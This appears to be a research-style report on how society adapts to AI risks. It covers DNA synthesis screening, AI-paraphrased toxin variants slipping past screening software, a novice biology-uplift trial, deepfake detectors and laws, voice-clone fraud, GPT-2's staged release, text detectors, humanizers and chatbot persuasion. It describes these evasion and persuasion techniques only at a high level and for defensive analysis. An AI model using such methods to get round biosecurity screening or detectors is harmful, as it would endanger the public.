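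The United Kingdom published guidance in 2024 that covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. These rules and similar ones in New Zealand were still proposals when Zakaria and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2026.

American rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. Suppliers that don't sell to Americans lack this incentive, and they are the ones for which screening is most needed.

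### A private warning about AI-designed proteins

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could disguise a known toxin. Screening software checks DNA orders for resemblance to known threats, but AI protein-design tools can rewrite a protein so that it looks different and may still do the same thing. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

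Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to generate variants of the poison ricin on a computer, and asked DNA companies to check whether their software would catch them. Nearly all got through. Microsoft names two companies in this first test, while The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, mentions four. The researchers took their results to a workshop in October 2023, where an official who then led biosecurity at the National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper.

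They followed his advice and used the software industry's method of coordinated disclosure, but allowed much longer than the usual 90 days. For ten months they worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute an upgrade. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says they delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the upgrade. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, appeared in December 2024, and the journal Science published the full study in October 2025.

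*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested screening software on a much larger set of designs. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the researchers generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The software caught nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the variants. After the upgrade, it missed about 3%. Press reports that "up to 100%" of variants escaped, such as eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, refer to the worst result in the early ricin test, not the average across the full set.

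This is the clearest small success of private warning in biosecurity. It worked partly because few people had to act. A handful of firms make the screening software, and several of them joined the study. Upgrading their products protected every supplier that used them.

The success is small for several reasons. The upgrade does nothing at suppliers that don't screen orders. Nobody made the proteins in the study, so it is unclear how many of the variants would have worked. Diggans said that "close to zero" people had ever tried to order a malicious protein, which makes it impossible to measure how much harm the upgrade prevented. The researchers were also somewhat lucky, because their design tools were already public and other people could have found the same weakness during the ten months of secrecy.

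The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. Some of the government agencies and experts they consulted wanted full openness so that other scientists could build on the work, while others wanted restraint. They compromised on tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, holds the data and code and sorts them by how dangerous they are. Researchers who request access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. The company says it knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally endorsed this approach.

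Tiered access is a form of staged release for knowledge. It suits this case because the people who most need the details are a small professional group that a committee can identify. It would be much harder to use for a flaw in hospital computers, because the warning would have to reach thousands of administrators.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's later, harder test of the upgraded software. Two of the four products coped well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to produce a protein that both works and evades the upgraded software. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins with almost no resemblance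 to natural ones. Software that predicts what a protein does could help, but none is ready for use.

### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

Screening matters more if AI also helps people who lack the skill to use dangerous DNA. Toner thought the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give such help.

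Most of those tests measured a model's knowledge, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with a model's help. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters for dangerous topics were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, in this case a harmless one.

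The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hardly anyone in either group did, and both the researchers and the forecasters they surveyed had expected far more people to succeed.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for all three, by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
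| Researchers' own assumption for all three | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The first row represents four people with AI and five without, so it can't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results across all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

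Some of the trial's results suggest why AI helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because handling skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

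The trial is fairly good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about the danger from real attackers. Attackers with more training might get more out of a model, and they could work for longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the DNA, and screening can stop them at that point.

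The trial also does not show how much of the buffer is left. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Other developers also catch up quickly. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a model with new reasoning abilities, four months after OpenAI previewed it. DeepSeek also published its model's weights. By late 2026 anyone could probably download a model as capable as those in the trial. If the trial's estimates are right, that alone adds a modest danger. A later model that helps novices much more is the greater concern, and a trial of older models cannot show how soon such a model will be widely available.

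### Why vaccines, masks and clean air take years

Horvitz imagined screening software that updates in the background, as Windows does. That is realistic for software at a few hundred companies. But if a dangerous pathogen gets past screening and starts to spread, the remaining defences are physical, and people have to make, deliver and use them.

Vaccines take a long time to develop and deliver, even when they can be designed quickly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the company Moderna had a vaccine design within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December, after companies had tested for side effects, waited for enough trial participants to catch the disease to show whether the vaccines worked, and set up production. Eleven months was still a record. The mumps vaccine of the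 1960s, usually given as the previous record, took about four years. The speed of the COVID-19 vaccines depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. In much of the world, delivery then took longer than development. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

An international programme aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. That would save many lives, but 100 days is still long enough for a fast-spreading disease to reach most countries, and billions of people would then have to wait for their doses.

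Governments can stockpile masks before an outbreak because a good mask filters many pathogens. But the masks have to be in the right place when the outbreak starts, and they expire. The United States used much of its reserve in the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not fully replenish it. In early 2020 the reserve held about 12 million usable N95 masks, the type that filters out most fine particles, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Modern health departments also have less control over hospitals, care homes and the public than the British army had over its soldiers in 1915.

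Cleaning indoor air requires work on one building at a time. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can all reduce the spread of disease, but the owner usually pays while the occupants benefit. Researchers reported in 1942 that ultraviolet lamps had reduced the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia. Later trials in other schools gave less clear results, and the lamps are still rare outside hospitals. The main American society of ventilation engineers published its first standard for controlling airborne infection only in 2023, and the standard is binding only where a government or building owner adopts it.

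Masks and clean air do have one advantage over screening software, which needs to recognise a threat. They work against airborne pathogens, whether natural or designed, so governments can start paying for them before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be.

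## Deepfakes, from 2017 to the laws of 2025 and 2026

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or speech made with AI. Unlike synthetic DNA, they harmed people from the start. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped onto the performers. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on them that December, and within weeks anyone could download a free program to make more.

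Nobody planned deepfakes as an early release, but they had the features that advocates of early release look for. The first fakes often flickered around the edges of the face, and making one took many pictures of the target and hours of computing. Convincing video of an entirely invented scene did not become cheap until about 2025, so societies had roughly seven years to prepare. They prepared unevenly. Many detectors fail on the newest video generators, few people see the labels that record where an image came from, and American victims waited more than seven years for a federal law. Yet the deepfakes many people feared in the 2024 elections did little measurable damage.

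### How detectors learn, and why new generators defeat them

A detector is usually a neural network. Researchers show it thousands of images labelled real or fake and adjust it until its scores separate the two groups. The training set in *VIGIL* (2026), for instance, has 20,000 of each. Researchers don't specify what the network should look for. It may learn to spot the faint boundary where software blends a new face into a head, or a regular pattern that one type of generator leaves in the pixels, but a generator that works differently may leave neither.

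The network can also learn differences unrelated to forgery. If the fake images in a training set are more compressed than the real ones, it can score well just by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a collection of millions of images used to test detectors. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

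Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item:

AUROC = P(score of fake > score of real).

A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

Facebook and several partners ran the first large public test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, in 2019 and 2020. They offered $1 million in prizes and supplied more than 100,000 clips made with paid actors. The best model on the public test set was right about 83% of the time. The winning model was right 65% of the time on a hidden set, which included videos unlike those in training.

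Four years later, Deepfake-Eval-2024 collected fakes that people had shared on social media. Freely available detectors lost about half their AUROC on these fakes, a drop that would leave even a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. No commercial product reached 90% accuracy.

The gap was still there in 2026. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking, and compared them with 271 real clips. They tested nine detectors that researchers had published in 2025 and 2026 but had trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. All nine did worse than on a collection of face swaps and animated faces. Four of them show the range:

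| Detector | AUROC on face swaps and animated faces | AUROC on the new clips |
|---|---:|---:|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |

The detector Effort scored only 13.6% on clips from xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

Newer training data helps, though not reliably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its average score rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%. Retraining on clips from a second generator barely changed the average, and using clips from a third lowered it. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, but defenders can't be sure that training a detector on the latest fakes will prepare it for the next generator.

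People did little better. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 70% to 75% of those in two collections dominated by altered faces and lip movements. They also called 24% of the real videos fake. They recognised only 25% of the fakes from one generator that anyone can download, so they suspected those clips about as often as real ones. Detectors did comparatively well on the same clips, which suggests that people and software notice different things. Outside a laboratory, viewers can also use sound and context.

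Even an accurate detector is hard to use on a large platform, because most videos are real. Suppose one video in 1,000 is fake, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of real videos and 90% of fake ones. For every 1,000 videos, it will flag about 101, of which about 100 will be real.

### Signed records of where an image came from

Another approach is to record an image's origin when somebody makes it. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to write a common standard. A camera or editing program records how it made the file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

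Better generators don't weaken this defence, because the check doesn't rely on visible flaws in a fake. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many platforms delete it when a user uploads a file. As long as most genuine photographs have no record, viewers can infer very little from a missing one. The signing can also fail. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that was not authentic.

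Many companies have adopted the standard. Leica sold the first camera with it in 2023, Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, and OpenAI attaches such records to its images and videos. But social platforms often don't show this information to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a valid record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice that was easy to miss. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on several platforms that year and found that about 30% were correctly labelled.

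European law requires the makers of AI generators to mark the generators' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that legislators postponed this duty to 2 December 2026. By then, deepfakes will have been public for nine years. The duty will be difficult to enforce for open-weight models, because users can remove the code that adds the mark.

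### Seven years to a federal law

Reddit banned the forum for these videos in February 2018. In July 2019 Virginia became the first American state to act, extending its law on "revenge pornography" to fake images. Texas banned deepfakes meant to influence an election that September, and California adopted laws on both subjects in October. By April 2026 at least 45 states had laws on intimate deepfakes or related technology, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*.

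National remedies took very different lengths of time. The delays below start in December 2017, when Cole's report appeared.

| Remedy | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Virginia makes sharing fake intimate images a crime | July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| South Korea makes it a crime nationally | June 2020 | 2 years 6 months |
| The United States makes it a federal crime | May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
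| American platforms must remove the images | May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| The EU bans the tools | December 2026 | 9 years |

Australia was an exception, because a 2018 law written mainly for real intimate images also covered altered ones.

In the United States, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or fake. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that a fake counts if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real image. Websites and apps that mainly carry users' own material had another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 for each violation,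 according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

A victim has to find the image before asking for its removal, and copies can reappear elsewhere. The Act doesn't require platforms to share hashes of removed images, but Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* says the FTC's chairman asked them to consider doing so, so that other sites could block the same files.

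### Grok and the European ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X limited the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January and said five days later that Grok would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain brought into force a law that Parliament had already passed, making it an offence to create such images. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's data protection regulator later opened a formal inquiry.

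xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could restrict every user at once. Other companies already refused such requests. After eight years of similar abuse, the danger was obvious, so ignorance cannot explain why xAI released the tool without adequate safeguards.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act could apply to only some of Grok's images. Many showed people in bikinis, and according to National Law Review, an ordinary swimsuit picture would probably fall outside the law. Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, xAI sued to block that law. Masnick (2026), who writes for the site Techdirt, condemns the apps but agrees with xAI that the ban is far too broad and probably violates the right to free speech.

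The EU acted within a year of the scandal by amending its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed changes to simplify the Act, and members of the European Parliament added a ban on nudification tools to them. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban covers tools made for nudification, general tools without reasonable safeguards, and people who use AI to make nudified images. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

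When the ban took effect on 2 December, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. The ban may be easier to enforce through app stores than against hundreds of small websites. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) cites a count of 483 million downloads of nudify apps by April 2026.

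### First prosecutions in the United States

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Hindustan Times' *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act* reports that he harassed at least six women, sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her with her father, and posted more than 700 images to a site for child sexual abuse material.

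*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported Strahler's 15-year sentence that September. The sentence is weak evidence for the new law. Strahler's messages to the women ran from December 2024 to June 2025, so the Act was in force only for the last few weeks. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which were already federal crimes. TechSpot gives a maximum of three years under the Act for images of minors, so the older laws probably account for most of his sentence.

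By July prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images, each against a man who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays doubts from the publication Court Watch about whether the Act will help in more isolated cases, such as a teenager who makes one picture of a classmate. In June the government used other powers to seize websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

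Enforcement against platforms began in May with warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide to where people can complain if a platform ignores their request for 48 hours. Neither the letters nor the guide shows how many images platforms now remove on time.

### The elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Days later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

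Researchers found much less harm from election deepfakes than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer, and found no evidence that they changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified.

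This is limited evidence that early exposure had prepared voters. Warnings may have made people more careful, and companies did block some fakes. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But Kapoor and Narayanan offer a simpler explanation, which is that people who wanted to mislead voters already had cheap methods, such as old footage with a false caption, and audiences mostly accepted what fitted their existing views. If they are right, deepfakes would have had little effect in 2024 even without seven years of warning.

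The studies may also have missed fakes shared in private messages, and they cover weaker generators than those of 2026, when AI-made advertisements appeared in the American midterm campaign. They provide little evidence about persuasion through conversation, which doesn't need a fake video.

General suspicion also does harm. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video may become a weaker safeguard against such denials as people learn to doubt it too.

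### Cloned voices and what banks changed

The first widely reported fraud with a cloned voice, a 2019 case that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, cost a British energy company about €220,000. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes. Nobody has a good total for such losses, because most fraud statistics do not separate cloned voices from ordinary impersonation.

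Many banks were more vulnerable because they used customers' voices as passwords. In February 2023 a journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a cloned voice. The bank kept its system, which it considered safer than security questions. In March 2024 OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. OpenAI was trying to create an adaptation buffer, but rival companies already sold voice cloning to the public. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers.

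The more useful changes work even when nobody recognises the fake. American financial regulators told banks in November 2024 to look for suspicious patterns in accounts and use several forms of identification. Some companies now require staff to call back on a known number before they pay. Starling Bank in Britain advised families to agree on a secret phrase. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and they can hold suspicious payments for longer. Because the banks bear the loss, they have a reason to stop the payment however convincing the voice was. Americans who approve a payment themselves have no comparable general right to a refund.

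### Why victims of sexual deepfakes waited longest

Sexual images were the first harm from deepfakes and remained the most common. The European Parliament cites estimates that up to 95% of online deepfakes are pornography made without consent, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025.

American officials at first paid more attention to dangers other than sexual deepfakes. In December 2019 Congress ordered reports on how foreign governments might use deepfakes and authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology. Victims of sexual deepfakes got federal protection more than five years later. After the fake Biden calls, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission took 18 days to declare that the existing law on automated calls covered cloned voices.

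That comparison is a little unfair, because the communications regulator only had to interpret a law, while Congress had to write one. Legislators also had to avoid restricting lawful speech, and a long-standing American law protected platforms from most liability for what users post. In Europe, EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* blames image and reputation laws written before synthetic images existed. EU countries have until June 2027 to make sharing deepfake porn a crime.

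Legal difficulty does not fully explain the delay, since Virginia and South Korea acted much sooner. Most early victims were actresses, private women and girls, who had little influence over legislation and often could not identify the person responsible. Political interest grew when the victims or their supporters were more prominent. Fake images of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X in January 2024. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June, after the family of a Texas schoolgirl asked for his help, and Melania Trump later campaigned for it. In Europe, Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography in the year Parliament banned the tools. The timing fits the pattern, but it doesn't prove that politicians acted because they had become targets.

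South Korea's early law did not protect victims well either. In 2024 journalists uncovered chat groups in which students at many schools and universities traded fake nudes of their classmates. Thousands of young women responded by deleting their social media accounts.

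## Machine-written text and persuasion, from GPT-2 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, partly to give other people time to prepare. This was the first deliberate trial of whether weaker versions of a model can help a society get ready for stronger ones. Researchers used the time to study how to detect machine-written text, and by 2026 the best detectors rarely made mistakes on long passages. People have done much less to prepare for persuasive chatbots, which are now better than champion debaters at changing minds in conversation.

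### The four stages of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue it for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), which announced the model, listed four ways people might abuse such models: writing misleading news, impersonating others, filling social media with fake or abusive posts, and automating spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model and published the smallest of four versions.

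| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---:|
| 124 million | February | not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for the delay. OpenAI wanted to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. It also hoped researchers would find ways to reduce misuse and ordinary readers would become somewhat more sceptical of written text. The company knew others could reproduce its work, but expected few to do so at first.

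OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The scores in the table come from a later survey by the Cornell team. OpenAI treated the small gap in scores between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. That comparison left out the gap between the 355-million-parameter version and the full model, which was more than four times as large.

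The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies and found that it could then write consistent propaganda. An existing detector missed most of this output but almost never flagged human writing, so an investigator would have grounds to suspect an account if the detector flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts.

OpenAI also tested its own detectors. A simple one, which counted words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% of the time on text from the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A better detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version. OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use.

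One of these experiments showed a problem with releasing the weakest version first. Detectors trained on the larger versions' text worked well on text from the smaller ones, but detectors trained on the smaller versions' text did worse on text from the larger ones. OpenAI partly solved this in May by publishing hundreds of thousands of text samples from all four sizes, which let researchers train detectors on the full model's writing six months before OpenAI released the model.

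### The replica and what people did with nine months

OpenAI soon lost control of the release timetable. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the replica cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers.

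OpenAI released the full model anyway, to complete what it called a test case. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. People on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no working code, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest. They said they could not observe governments or skilled criminal groups.

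Researchers made good use of the nine months. One team built a tool that highlights words a language model would be likely to choose. With it, untrained people recognised machine-written text 72% of the time, up from 54% without it. Several developers followed OpenAI's cautious approach, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, began a project on when to publish risky research. OpenAI also testified before Congress.

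There is little sign that anyone outside this small community prepared. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows how some of the press treated the final stage of GPT-2's release, and suggests that harmless early versions can reduce alarm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks, then reversed the decision within months. They would probably have had a policy ready if they had used GPT-2 to prepare.

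The trial is also a weak test of whether staged release prevents harm, because GPT-2 may have been too limited to do much harm however it was released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that developers still had no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on social effects could take weeks, months or years. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion also planned a staged release, but the model's weights leaked 12 days after the first stage.

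### Text detectors since ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2019 detector only had to recognise text from GPT-2. In January 2023 the company released another detector, for text from many different models. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to a notice on the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

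Commercial detectors have since done much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only one detector, Pangram, could keep false positives, meaning human texts wrongly flagged as AI, to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. BFI's 2025 summary of the research, published under the same title, says open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. All three commercial tools lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words, the length of many social media posts, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

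Tests in 2026 mostly confirmed that the best tools can separate purely human from purely AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither tool made a mistake. A sample that small could easily miss a false positive rate of half a percent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found a gap between the two tools, with overall scores of 0.982 for Pangram and 0.909 for GPTZero.

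General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports almost no false positives on 9,687 human-written documents, and a cost of $27 per 1,000 documents for one such model, against $376 for Pangram. Better models have made better detectors possible, although OpenAI's 2019 expectation that detection would get harder as models grew may be true for a fixed detector.

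Texts that a person and an AI wrote together are harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, none of which should have been flagged. Both detectors made very few mistakes when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. When "mixed" labels and less certain verdicts also counted, GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the same two detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram classed 108 of these as AI, while GPTZero classed them as human.

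Writers can also try to evade detection with "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects advertisements for these programs alongside detector makers' claims of up to 99.98% accuracy. Both the advertisements and the accuracy claims come from companies promoting their own products.

### How schools and universities changed assessment

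Even an accurate detector is a poor basis for punishing a student. If 10,000 students write their own essays and a detector wrongly flags 0.5%, 50 honest students come under suspicion. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Vanderbilt University switched off its detector that August, partly because of the risk of false accusations.

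Some universities changed their assessments instead. The University of Sydney divided its assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise in person, and open ones, in which students may use AI. Several American campuses returned to handwritten exams. Like a bank's rule of calling back on a known number, a supervised exam works however well the latest model writes. But supervision takes staff time and doesn't suit a long research essay. A few prominent examples also cannot show how far most schools have changed.

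Education was in a good position to adapt because teachers could see the problem within weeks of ChatGPT's release and each institution could change its own rules. But they acted after students already had the tool, so the staged release of GPT-2 had done little to help them.

### How persuasive chatbots are

In 2019, OpenAI warned mainly about text that people would read, and it listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits of language models. Later experiments suggest that much of the models' persuasive power comes from conversation.

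In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1.

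A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

The study also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| Using ten times the computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
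| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The figure in the second row is for open-weight models; the gain for commercial models was smaller. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size, so keeping the largest models private would not stop strong persuasion from spreading.

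Factual claims seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

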